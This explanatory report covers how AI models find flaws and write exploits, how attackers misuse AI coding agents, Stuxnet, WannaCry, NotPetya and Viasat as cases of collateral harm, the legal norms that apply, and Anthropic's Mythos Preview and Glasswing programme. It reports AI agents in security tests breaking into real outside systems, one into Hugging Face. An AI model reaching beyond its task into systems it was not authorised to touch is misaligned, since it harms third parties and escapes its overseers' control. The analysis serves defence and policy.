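# AI-Generated Exploits and Malware in Offensive Cyber Operations, and the Unintended Harm of Autonomous Cyber Tools

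## Exploits, malware and the work AI can do in an attack

An offensive cyber operation is an attempt to enter, spy on or damage computers that belong to somebody else. Criminal groups mount them for money, and governments for espionage or sabotage. AI models, chiefly the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, now do a growing share of the skilled work. They find flaws in software, write programs that exploit them, write malicious software and, in a few recent cases, carry an intrusion from one step to the next without a person's help. This lets attackers work faster and reach more targets. It also makes tools more likely to harm people their operators never meant to attack, as much simpler software had already done before language models existed.

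### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its makers meant to prevent. If a badly cut part in a door lock lets someone open it with a thin piece of metal instead of the key, that part is the vulnerability. Every lock of that model has it, whether or not anyone has noticed. NIST, the US standards agency, defines the word more widely to include weak security procedures, which in this analogy would include leaving a key under the doormat.

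A proof of concept shows that someone can trigger a vulnerability, while an exploit is a program or input that uses the vulnerability to gain access or control. Often a proof of concept only crashes the program. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, count such a crash as one of the hardest steps towards an exploit, because anyone who can cause it at will has located the flaw and understands what triggers it. These researchers, who work at the AI company Anthropic, tested models on flaws in Windows. Three of the models could crash the system through more than half of the flaws, but none of those three got from a crash to full control.

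A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, or an exploit for one, so called because the maker has had zero days to repair it. Once the flaw is public and has a fix, or patch, it becomes an N-day, and it stays open on every machine whose owner has not installed the patch. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and its installation on the affected machines. Attackers can read the announcement of a flaw too, and they can learn more from the patch itself by comparing the program before and after it to see what changed. Xiao and colleagues note that even with Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations, a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90 percent of machines, and a forced restart comes only on day 11.

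Malware is software written to harm, spy on or take over a computer. Attackers can use an exploit to break in and install it, but people also let malware in themselves by opening a harmful attachment. A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that 82 percent of known intrusions in 2025 involved no malware. Stolen or leaked passwords are a common way in.

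### The stages of an operation

An operation that relies on a software flaw has roughly five stages. The attackers find a flaw, build an exploit for it, use the exploit to get into a first machine, move from there through the rest of the network, and then steal data or destroy it. Throughout, they try to hide their tools and traces from the defenders' monitoring. Real operations often skip stages (a stolen password replaces the first two). Professional catalogues divide operations more finely, and the best known, MITRE ATT&CK, lists 14 tactics.

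AI's role in finding software flaws has changed quickly. In February 2024, DFRLab's *Hacking with AI*, a report from the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, judged language models no better than existing tools at discovering vulnerabilities. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that, according to CSIS's summary, found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser.

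Building the exploit used to be the bottleneck in an attack, because it often takes reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions from its finished form, and few people can do that. Xiao and colleagues find that the newest models have largely removed this bottleneck. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) recommends looking for such bottlenecks when judging what a model adds. A model changes little by helping with a stage that was already easy, but help with a bottleneck can change who is able to attack.

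Attackers often get in by deceiving a person, and language models were useful for that early on. Phishing emails trick people into giving up a password or opening a harmful file, and CSIS cites a Microsoft finding that people are 4.5 times more likely to click on a phishing email if AI wrote it.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines how attackers used AI at different stages of an attack, based on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these accounts, 69 percent used the company's Claude models to develop attack tools, mostly malware, and only 6.5 percent used them to move through a victim's network. This emphasis on preparation is partly to be expected, because 80 percent of the users worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Between the first and second halves of the year, however,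 tool development fell by 12 percent, while searching a victim's system for user accounts rose by 8.9 percent and automated data theft by 6.2 percent.

So far AI has mostly made familiar attacks faster and cheaper. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks but unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally. In November 2026 the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and said none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

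### Defenders do much of the same work

Most of the abilities useful in an attack are dual-use, meaning that they serve attackers and defenders alike. Software makers and security firms hunt for vulnerabilities in order to fix them, write proofs of concept to convince sceptical developers that a flaw is real, and build exploits to learn how serious it is. Companies also hire red teams, specialists who break into a client's network with permission and go through nearly every stage of a criminal attack without doing the damage. DFRLab found that a script or an email useful for hacking closely resembles one useful for a harmless task, which makes it hard to block the first and allow the second. Finished tools can be dual-use too. In the attacks that the NCSC described in November, the intruders used AI frameworks designed for red teaming.

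Defenders have also made large gains. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system that much of the internet runs on, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) attributes that figure to Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, who credited AI with speeding up both the finding and the fixing.

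AI does not help attackers and defenders equally. A patch protects a machine only once it is installed, and an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon expects attackers to benefit more, at least in the short term. Guru and colleagues think the advantage will shift to defenders in the long run, because AI can find bugs before new code is released, though they work for a company that sells such models. The two forecasts cover different periods, so both could be right. AI companies try to favour defenders with safeguards that stop models from giving harmful help, and with verified access, which gives vetted security workers abilities that other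 users do not have.

### Adviser, directed agent, unattended agent

When AI acts as an adviser, it answers questions and drafts text or code, and a person does everything else. In June 2023, DFRLab had four people, three of them with no coding experience, play hacking practice games with help from either ChatGPT or a search engine. The chatbot helped novices produce working code faster, but they were poorly equipped to spot its mistakes.

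An agent is an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal on its own. When a person directs it, the agent runs commands on real systems, while the person picks the target and makes the larger decisions. CSIS describes a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 in which a single operator directed every stage, using Claude Code and ChatGPT to survey hundreds of servers and refine exploits quickly. The direction can also be much looser. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, people set the strategy and ordered the data to be copied out at the end, but in between, the agent decided what to probe.

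AI acts unattended when nobody approves its steps during the intrusion. In spring 2026, CSIS called autonomous AI attacks "largely aspirational". *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an operation that Google reported that November, apparently against French media, entertainment and education websites. Google's analysts believe it was the first to run from start to finish with no human in the loop. People had still built the system and set it up, and a criminal group or a government may be behind an unattended attack.

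An autonomous cyber tool is software that chooses or carries out attack steps without a person approving each one. Worms have fitted that description for decades, but a conventional worm follows fixed rules, so an expert who reads its code can work out roughly what it will do. An AI agent can change its plan when it meets something unexpected, so nobody can predict its next step from its code. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) warns that an organisation that mistakes an automated tool for an autonomous one may reduce human oversight when it needs it most.

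### Harm that nobody intended

Collateral damage is harm to people or systems that the operator did not mean to attack. It can happen even when the tool works as intended, because other people depend on the target. If an attacker shuts down a hosting company to hurt one of its customers, the other customers' websites go down too, and a clinic that takes its bookings through one of those sites can't take them until it is restored.

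In other cases the tool itself spreads to machines the operator had no interest in. Worms carry this risk by design, since every infected machine searches for others to infect. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends that when companies estimate how severe an AI-assisted attack could be, they study precedents such as the Morris worm of 1988 and NotPetya, malware that spread far beyond Ukraine in 2017.

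An AI agent can also carry out an attack that nobody ordered, when it gets into an outsider's system while doing a legitimate task such as a security test. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into real systems while undergoing security tests, usually by simple methods such as logging in with details that someone had left exposed. One of them, an OpenAI agent, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Investigators of such cases have to ask why the agent treated an outsider's system as part of its task and why nothing in the test setup stopped it, whereas with a runaway worm they ask why its operator released it and what limits its code contained.

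### Kinds of evidence

Public knowledge of these events comes from laboratory tests, from threat reports that companies publish, and from investigations of single incidents.

In one of their controlled laboratory tests of AI hacking, Xiao and colleagues switched off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models and cut off internet access. They gave each model a patch for the Firefox browser and two versions of the relevant component, one from before the fix and one from after it. A grading program ran the model's exploit on both and accepted it only if it succeeded on the vulnerable version and failed on the repaired one, which ruled out success through some other fault. A test like this can show what a model is able to do, how often and at what cost, but it cannot show that criminals do the same. Ordinary users face safeguards, and the test left out finding victims, delivering the exploit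 and avoiding detection, all of which take time and money in a real campaign.

Attackers can take months to make use of what AI can do. At the start of November 2026, software makers were fixing flaws in record numbers, but British officials had seen no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. Both statements can be true, because more attackers can start using AI before the total number of break-ins changes much. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on 1 December the agency described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. This is another laboratory result, and at most a forecast of attacks.

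Threat reports draw on what companies see in their own business, whether that is users' requests to an AI developer or attacks on a security firm's clients. The reports are good evidence that real attackers use AI and of what they use it for, but poor evidence of how common any of this is. Guru and colleagues selected 832 accounts from a larger group of banned ones because those accounts had enough detail to classify. Their sample omits attackers whom Anthropic never caught or who used another company's model. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent between the two halves of the year, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also devised the score, and Claude graded one component of it. CrowdStrike counted 89 percent more attacks by AI-enabled adversaries in 2025 than in 2024, but CSIS points out that most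 of these attacks relied on existing methods, so the figure does not measure what AI added.

An incident investigation reconstructs one attack from logs, leftover files and, with luck, the attacker's own server. It is the best source for who was harmed, what they lost and how the attack was discovered. But one case cannot show how common such attacks are, and the organisation that writes the account is often the victim or the company whose model caused the damage. Identifying the people responsible is harder. Otto reports that Google based its attribution to Russian speakers on comments in the operation's code and named no group or state. CSIS expects such clues to become rarer, because a model's code and prose show few of the personal habits that analysts use to recognise an author.

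## Cyberweapons that spread beyond their targets: Stuxnet, WannaCry and NotPetya

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a worm written by Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell, began copying itself across the internet from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Within 24 hours it had reached about 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then online, according to the FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018). A friend told a reporter that Morris had meant it as a harmless experiment, and it carried no instructions to destroy anything. But Morris had let the worm sometimes add another copy to a machine it had already infected, and he badly misjudged how fast the copies would pile up. Machines became unusable under the load, and he later apologised in court, according to PC Gamer's *Remembering the Morris Worm, the first internet felony*. Clean-up cost between $200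 and $53,000 per site, according to court documents cited in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*.

The harm a worm does depends on how far it spreads and what each copy does to the computer it reaches. Morris's worm did almost nothing except copy itself, yet it brought university computers to a halt. Later worms had better-equipped authors who, unlike Morris, intended to cause damage. These authors differed widely in how much they controlled where the damage occurred.

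### Stuxnet

In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, reported a new worm, soon named Stuxnet. It was almost certainly built to wreck centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Sanger (2012), in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, reported that the United States and Israel had built the worm together in a secret programme called Olympic Games. The article relied on interviews with anonymous officials, and when it was published the United States had never admitted using a cyberweapon.

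Olympic Games began in 2006 under President George W. Bush. The attackers first sent in software that mapped the plant's control systems and sent the information back. American and Israeli engineers then wrote the worm and tested it on centrifuges of the same design, which Libya had handed over when it gave up its nuclear programme.

The control computers at Natanz were not connected to the internet, so the attackers relied on engineers and maintenance workers, some of them unwitting, to carry the worm inside. The attackers could not count on controlling it once it was there. A February 2011 analysis by the security company Symantec found that they had built everything the sabotage required into the program before releasing it. From then on, the code alone determined which machines to infect and which to sabotage.

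Stuxnet's makers built in limits. The worm looked for one particular industrial set-up on each machine it reached and began its sabotage only where it found a match. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers. The versions from 2009 and 2010 also had an expiry date and stopped infecting new machines after 24 June 2012, two to three years after they began spreading.

How the worm escaped is disputed. Officials told Sanger that an error in the code let it spread to an engineer's computer inside Natanz. When the engineer later went online elsewhere, the worm did not detect that its surroundings had changed and kept copying itself. Vice President Joe Biden blamed a modification by the Israelis, but Sanger could not establish who had introduced the error.

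Each copy of the worm kept a list of the computers it had passed through, and these records suggest a different route. From 3,280 samples, Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) identified them as companies in industrial automation and, most probably, the main manufacturer of Iran's centrifuges. The largest outbreak began at Behpajooh, an automation firm in Isfahan, in March 2010. A month later the worm spread from there to what was probably Iran's biggest steelmaker, which had links to dozens of other businesses, and by July it had reached companies in Russia and Belarus. On this evidence, Stuxnet was spreading through the outside world on its way to the plant and didn't need to escape from it. The records are better evidence than officials' recollections of a briefing, but they cover only a fraction of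 the infections and can't rule out that some copies also left Natanz.

Stuxnet's spread was hard to predict. The attackers infected the firm Behpajooh three times. The March 2010 infection led to 69 percent of all the cases Symantec could trace, while a nearly identical version planted there two months later hardly spread. At two of the other firms infected first, the worm never left the company network, as far as Kaspersky could tell. Gaps in the samples may explain some of these differences. If the pattern is real, the worm's reach depended mostly on whom its first victims did business with.

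By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet in more than 155 countries. About 60 percent were in Iran, and the remaining 40,000 or so were elsewhere. The true number was higher, because Symantec could count only machines that had contacted the attackers' servers. The American oil company Chevron found the worm on its systems in 2010 but did not disclose it for two years. Rozenshtein (2012) noted in *Stuxnet Infected Chevron* that the worm apparently did no damage there.

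The physical damage seems to have been confined to Natanz. Sanger's sources said that a version released shortly after the worm became public temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then spinning. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, estimated a similar number from international inspectors' reports, but dated the loss to late 2009 or early 2010, months before Stuxnet became public. The inspectors' counts are better evidence for the date, though they do not establish the cause, since centrifuges of this type break often (about a tenth of them a year, officials estimated) and a badly made batch could have failed all at once. Officials in the Obama administration believed the sabotage had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Outside experts were more doubtful, and the plant's output of enriched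 uranium rose in the months when the centrifuges failed.

When President Obama learned that the worm had escaped the plant, he asked whether it could do harm elsewhere. Sanger's article describes the answers as hedged, but in the GBH interview Sanger recalled that officials had assured the president it could not do such harm. Obama let the attacks continue, and no serious damage outside the plant has come to light. However, anyone could now study the code. Albright and colleagues warned at the time that hostile countries might attack American facilities with a modified version, and WTOP News' *America 250* (2026) still describes Stuxnet as a blueprint that attackers could follow.

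### WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware, malware that locks a computer's files and demands payment to release them, and it spread as a worm. It appeared on 12 May 2017 and hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. In December 2017 the American and British governments blamed North Korea.

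WannaCry was apparently meant to make money, and its creators do not seem to have cared who paid. Unlike Stuxnet, it did not check for a particular kind of equipment, so it could infect a hospital's computers as readily as a bank's. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) was badly affected, though it was not the specific target. According to the ICO, the data protection regulator, the attack disrupted at least 34 percent of the trusts that run hospitals and other services in England, and they cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments between 12 and 18 May. In five areas, patients had to travel further to reach an emergency department.

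Most of these numbers are uncertain. NHS bodies had records of only 6,912 cancellations, and the rest of the 19,000 is an estimate. Infosecurity Magazine's *NHS and Government to Blame for WannaCry, Says NAO* reports that nobody counted the lost appointments with family doctors or the ambulances sent elsewhere. The National Audit Office found no sign that any NHS organisation had paid the ransom, but the health department could not tell it how much the disruption had cost. The costs included outside consultants, data restoration and a weekend of overtime.

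Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, stopped WannaCry on the evening of the first day by triggering its kill switch, a condition under which the malware would stop locking machines. It is not clear that WannaCry's creators had intended the switch as a way to stop the attack. The timing also helped, because family doctors' surgeries usually close for the weekend.

The victims could have protected themselves. WannaCry relied on an N-day for which Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, and the ICO notes that every affected NHS organisation had the same weaknesses, which simple steps would have removed. Two months was then a fairly short time for a large organisation to take to install a patch, but attackers with AI can now turn a patch into an exploit much faster.

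### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry, NotPetya began disabling computers in Ukraine. Like WannaCry, it displayed a ransom demand, but its purpose was destruction, and paying was useless because the malware had damaged the data beyond recovery. In February 2018 the British government blamed the Russian military, and the United States did the same within hours, as Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reported. Russia denied responsibility.

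The attackers got NotPetya into Ukraine through accounting software that businesses there used to file their taxes. This starting point suited an attack on the Ukrainian economy, and it is the only real limit on the malware's spread that anyone has identified. The limit failed because foreign companies also pay taxes in Ukraine. Once NotPetya was in a local office, it could move through the company's internal network to offices in other countries.

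NotPetya cost the Danish shipping company Maersk $300 million and closed ports around the world. It also hit the American food company Mondelez and government computers in several countries. Reckitt Benckiser, the British maker of Dettol, had trouble with manufacturing and shipping for up to two months. The White House put the total cost at billions of dollars, according to the German broadcaster DW, and its press secretary called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history" (Fortune, 2018).

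The security firm ESET estimated that 80 percent of the damage fell in Ukraine. This is probably a share of infected machines rather than money, because a fifth of an early $1.2 billion estimate of companies' losses would be less than Maersk alone lost. Either way, NotPetya was more concentrated in one country than Stuxnet, which had about 60 percent of its infections in Iran. But a company in Denmark or the United States that caught NotPetya could lose the use of its computers, whereas Stuxnet would have left it only an unwanted program to remove.

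| | Stuxnet | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed to | United States and Israel (Sanger) | North Korea | Russian military |
| Apparent target | Centrifuges at Natanz | Anyone who might pay | Organisations in Ukraine |
| What limited the harm | Sabotage only on matching equipment; expiry date | Kill switch, triggered by an outsider | Entry through Ukrainian accounting software |
| What failed | Business links carried copies out of the first Iranian firms | No selection of victims | Company networks carried it abroad |
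| Who else was hit | Around 40,000 computers outside Iran, apparently with little damage | Health services and others in at least 100 countries | Maersk, Mondelez, Reckitt Benckiser and others |
| Estimated cost | About 1,000 centrifuges; no total for the clean-up | Unknown even for the NHS (National Audit Office) | Billions of dollars (White House, quoted by DW) |

### What a designer can limit in advance

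Stuxnet's target check was the most effective limit in any of these cases. It did not stop the worm from spreading, but it limited the damage. The makers knew exactly which equipment they wanted to destroy, and that equipment was rare, so copies that reached other systems had nothing to sabotage. Such a check is much harder to write when the target is an ordinary office computer. NotPetya's victims in Kyiv and Copenhagen ran the same software, so the malware would have needed some other way to tell them apart.

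Limiting a worm's spread works against its purpose. Albright and colleagues pointed out that Stuxnet needed to spread to have a good chance of being carried on a USB stick to an isolated control system. Symantec thought the attackers may have accepted infections outside their target as necessary. An error may also have increased the spread.

An expiry date can stop malware on machines that nobody can reach any more, but the designer has to choose the date before knowing how the operation will go. A kill switch can be used in response to events, but only if the malware can receive the signal, and the computers that mattered most to Stuxnet's makers were the least able to receive one.

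### Viasat

A cyber tool can harm unintended victims without copying itself. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled satellite modems belonging to customers of the American company Viasat. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attackers directed the operation themselves, breaking into the network the company used to manage its modems and sending a destructive command to many of them at once.

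In May 2022 Western governments blamed Russia for the cyberattack. The UK government said in *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* (2022) that the primary target was probably the Ukrainian military. In *Attribution of Russia's Malicious Cyber Activity Against Ukraine* (2022), Blinken said the attack was meant to disrupt Ukrainian command and control and had "spillover impacts" in other countries.

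Viasat counted several thousand affected customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. They included internet users in Poland, Germany, Britain, France and the Czech Republic, according to *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an entry in a legal database run by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn. Company officials later said that 40,000 to 45,000 modems had gone offline and that thousands never came back. The British government quoted Viasat as saying that the terminals could not be repaired. But Viasat said in its own report that a factory reset would restore them, though sending new ones was often quicker, and that it had shipped nearly 30,000 by the end of March.

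One customer was Enercon, a German wind turbine manufacturer, which used the satellite link to monitor 5,800 turbines in central Europe with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. The turbines kept running, contrary to some accounts that they malfunctioned, and grid operators could still control them, as Enercon explained in a statement carried by Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*. But the company could no longer check on or service the turbines remotely, so owners had to report faults themselves. Technicians visited the wind farms to replace modems or switch them to mobile networks. Reconnecting 95 percent of the turbines took almost eight weeks, until 19 April.

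Mark Colaluca, Viasat's security chief, said at a conference in 2023 that the company had not known a large wind farm relied on its service, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* (2023). The attackers probably didn't know either. But they could hardly have overlooked the attack's wider reach, because the servers they had broken into showed them how many modems were online. Colaluca also described a second stage in which they went after particular terminals, so they could aim more narrowly when they wanted to.

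### The law of armed conflict

The oldest rules on this subject come from the law of armed conflict. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, forbids indiscriminate attacks, which strike soldiers and civilians without distinction. An attack is indiscriminate if the attackers do not direct it at a specific military objective, or if they use a weapon that they cannot aim at one or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. A separate rule on proportionality forbids attacks on military targets if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

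The treaty was written with bombs and shells in mind. The *Tallinn Manual*, which a group of legal experts wrote at the invitation of the Tallinn centre, interprets how such rules apply to computers. It is influential, but no state has to follow it. The manual applies the bans on indiscriminate attacks and on weapons whose effects nobody can control to cyber operations. The experts judged malware by the damage it does, so in their view malware that spreads widely through civilian computers but harms only the intended military equipment is not indiscriminate. That reasoning favours a design like Stuxnet's.

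NotPetya does badly by the same standard. The attackers distributed it through software that ordinary businesses used, which makes it hard to identify a specific military objective, and they had no evident means of containing it. Most of the victims in Ukraine were civilians too, so the concentration of damage there is a weak defence.

The ban may not apply to NotPetya, for two reasons. First, the law of armed conflict covers only acts connected with an armed conflict, and although there was fighting in eastern Ukraine in 2017, Russia denied being a party to it. Second, the ban covers only "attacks", which the experts define as operations reasonably expected to injure people or damage objects. They disagreed on whether a computer that merely stops working counts as damaged. Most thought it does if physical parts have to be replaced, and some would include a computer that needs its operating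 system reinstalled. On the narrower view, much of what NotPetya did falls outside the ban.

Viasat is a closer case, because the Ukrainian military used the network. The legal question is whether the attackers expected the harm to civilians to be excessive. Lost internet access for tens of thousands of households is a modest harm by the standards of war, and the harm to the wind farms counts only if the attackers could have foreseen it. WannaCry falls outside this body of law because it was extortion in peacetime, whoever was behind it.

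### Principles for responsible offence

Few cyber operations take place in a war, so some governments and researchers have proposed rules for those outside war. The UN General Assembly has endorsed voluntary peacetime norms, including one against states damaging critical infrastructure, according to an article in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law.

Britain has described its practice in more detail than most countries. Its National Cyber Force, a joint unit of the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, carries out offensive operations daily. The force's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) commits it to three principles. Operations must be accountable, meaning lawful and ethical. They must be precise, which requires planners to understand the systems involved well enough to time and target the effect. They must also be calibrated, which requires planners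 to assess the impact, including the risk of escalation, and adjust as circumstances change. The tools must be predictable and controllable, and every operation must pass several stages of approval before it begins.

British officials deliberately contrasted their own cyber operations with NotPetya. The Record's *UK says its offensive cyber operations are ‘accountable, precise, and calibrated’* notes that the government had called that attack reckless. The worm shut ports around the world, so it was plainly neither precise nor controllable, and a state that denies an operation does not account for it to anyone. Secrecy also limits Britain's accountability. The National Cyber Force says it generally does not acknowledge its operations because ambiguity makes them more effective. Ministers, judges and a parliamentary committee can examine what it does, but other countries and the public mostly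 have to rely on its assurances.

In *Responsible Cyber Offense*, Adams, Aitel and colleagues (2021) tried to write rules that outsiders could check. They argue that broad political bans fail because no major power will give up a useful method without reason to think its rivals will too. Major powers might, however, agree to avoid particular careless techniques, which often leave traces that investigators can find. The paper's main example is a pair of espionage campaigns. Russian hackers who broke into the software company SolarWinds gained access to thousands of networks, but concentrated on a few targets and disabled almost all of their other hidden entrances without using them. Chinese hackers who exploited Microsoft's Exchange email software broke into every vulnerable server they could find and left behind entrances with passwords that any criminal could guess, exposing tens of thousands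 of bystanders to ransomware gangs.

They propose six norms. States should test their tools before use, avoid indiscriminate targeting, stay out of prohibited targets such as medical devices, even as a route to other systems, limit automation, stop criminals from using the access they create, and oversee their operators properly. On automation, they write that in almost all cases "a smarter worm is a safer and more responsible worm". A worm should have clear limits on where it can spread, a kill switch its operator can use at any time, and checks that confine its effects to valid targets.

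NotPetya broke the norms on targeting and automation. It less clearly broke the norm on testing, because it may have worked exactly as intended. Stuxnet met the norms only in part. Its makers tested it at great expense and confined the sabotage to valid targets, but the worm had no effective limit on its spread and no kill switch that could reach every copy. By Sanger's account, it also failed to detect its surroundings correctly. Adams and colleagues had in mind checks that engineers write into the code and can test before release, so their argument applies less easily to an AI agent, which does not follow fixed rules.

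One objection to such rules is that they restrain only those who accept them. Britain did not make NotPetya, so no British principles would have prevented it. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) notes that there is still no commonly accepted framework for distinguishing responsible cyberattacks from irresponsible ones. Adams and colleagues concede that their norms would not stop blatantly dangerous behaviour in the near term. They expect two more modest gains: the United States could explain which Russian operations it objects to, instead of protesting at every phishing email, and even a reckless government might hold back for fear that a careless attack would provoke retaliation or turn other countries against it.

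Enforcing a ban may be harder than getting states to accept it. Russia is a party to Additional Protocol I, so it had formally agreed to the ban on indiscriminate attacks long before 2017, but it had no reason to expect serious consequences. The American and British governments took almost eight months to blame Russia publicly for NotPetya. They took less than three months after the attack on Viasat, and new sanctions on Russia followed in the same week. Kristina Walter of the US National Security Agency, which had worked on the attribution, said that the sanctions hurt Russia financially but confirmed that they were not explicitly tied to the hack.

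## Finding unknown flaws: Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes the month of testing that showed this. Anthropic had no plans to release the model to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies and software projects access so that they could repair their code before attackers had anything comparable.

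### What changed after 2025

AI systems could already find unknown flaws in 2025. That August, Google announced that its AI agent, Big Sleep, had found its first 20 flaws in open-source software. In the same month, seven automated systems competed in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 real ones. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 flaws, according to TechInformed.

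In March 2026 Anthropic still described Opus 4.6 as much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Its main comparison between that model and Mythos Preview used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the code that makes web pages interactive. Opus 4.6 turned them into a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

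The test measured exploit writing, because the flaws were already known and Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had since fixed them. The exploits ran against the JavaScript component alone, without the rest of the browser's defences. The figure of 181 counts successful attempts, so it may include many exploits for the same flaw.

In another test that also covers finding flaws, Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they can cause on a scale of one to five. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level five, full control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

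Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this work. Carlini and colleagues attribute its abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If they are right, any company that makes its model better at programming may also make it better at hacking. Using the model to write exploits also takes little security expertise. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. In February, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and it found that Mythos Preview substantially exceeded that trend.

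Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. The oldest that Anthropic had found by April was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, was 16 years old. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw. A flaw's age suggests how well hidden it was, but not how dangerous it is. The OpenBSD flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely, and the researchers thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. A flaw in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, was more serious because it could have let a criminal run a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. The developers have since fixed all three flaws.

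The search that found the OpenBSD flaw took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000, and it turned up several dozen other findings.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

Carlini and colleagues also think defenders will gain more in the end. They compare such models to fuzzers, which feed software huge amounts of random input to make it crash. When fuzzers first became widely used, people worried that attackers would find more flaws with them. Attackers did, but fuzzers are now a standard tool for protecting software. The researchers were more worried about the transition, when a new model can find flaws much faster than anyone can repair them.

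Anthropic also lacked safeguards it trusted to block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to test new ones on a less capable model first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

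The secrecy made Anthropic's claims hard to check. More than 99 percent of the flaws were still unfixed in April, so the company could not responsibly describe them. For some, it published a hash, or digital fingerprint, of its report. Once a flaw is fixed and Anthropic releases the report, anyone can check it against the hash. A match proves that Anthropic had the report when it published the hash, but only the software's developers or independent testers can establish that the flaw is real and serious.

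### From discovery to repair

In the first month, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws (those in the top two of four severity levels), according to Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

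Nobody outside the programme can tell how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners have fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's public figures never include the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

Those figures cover open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Coopersmith (2026) passed on the first figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws privately to the maintainers of 281 projects, who had fixed 97 of them, or 6 percent. They had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws, or 14 percent.

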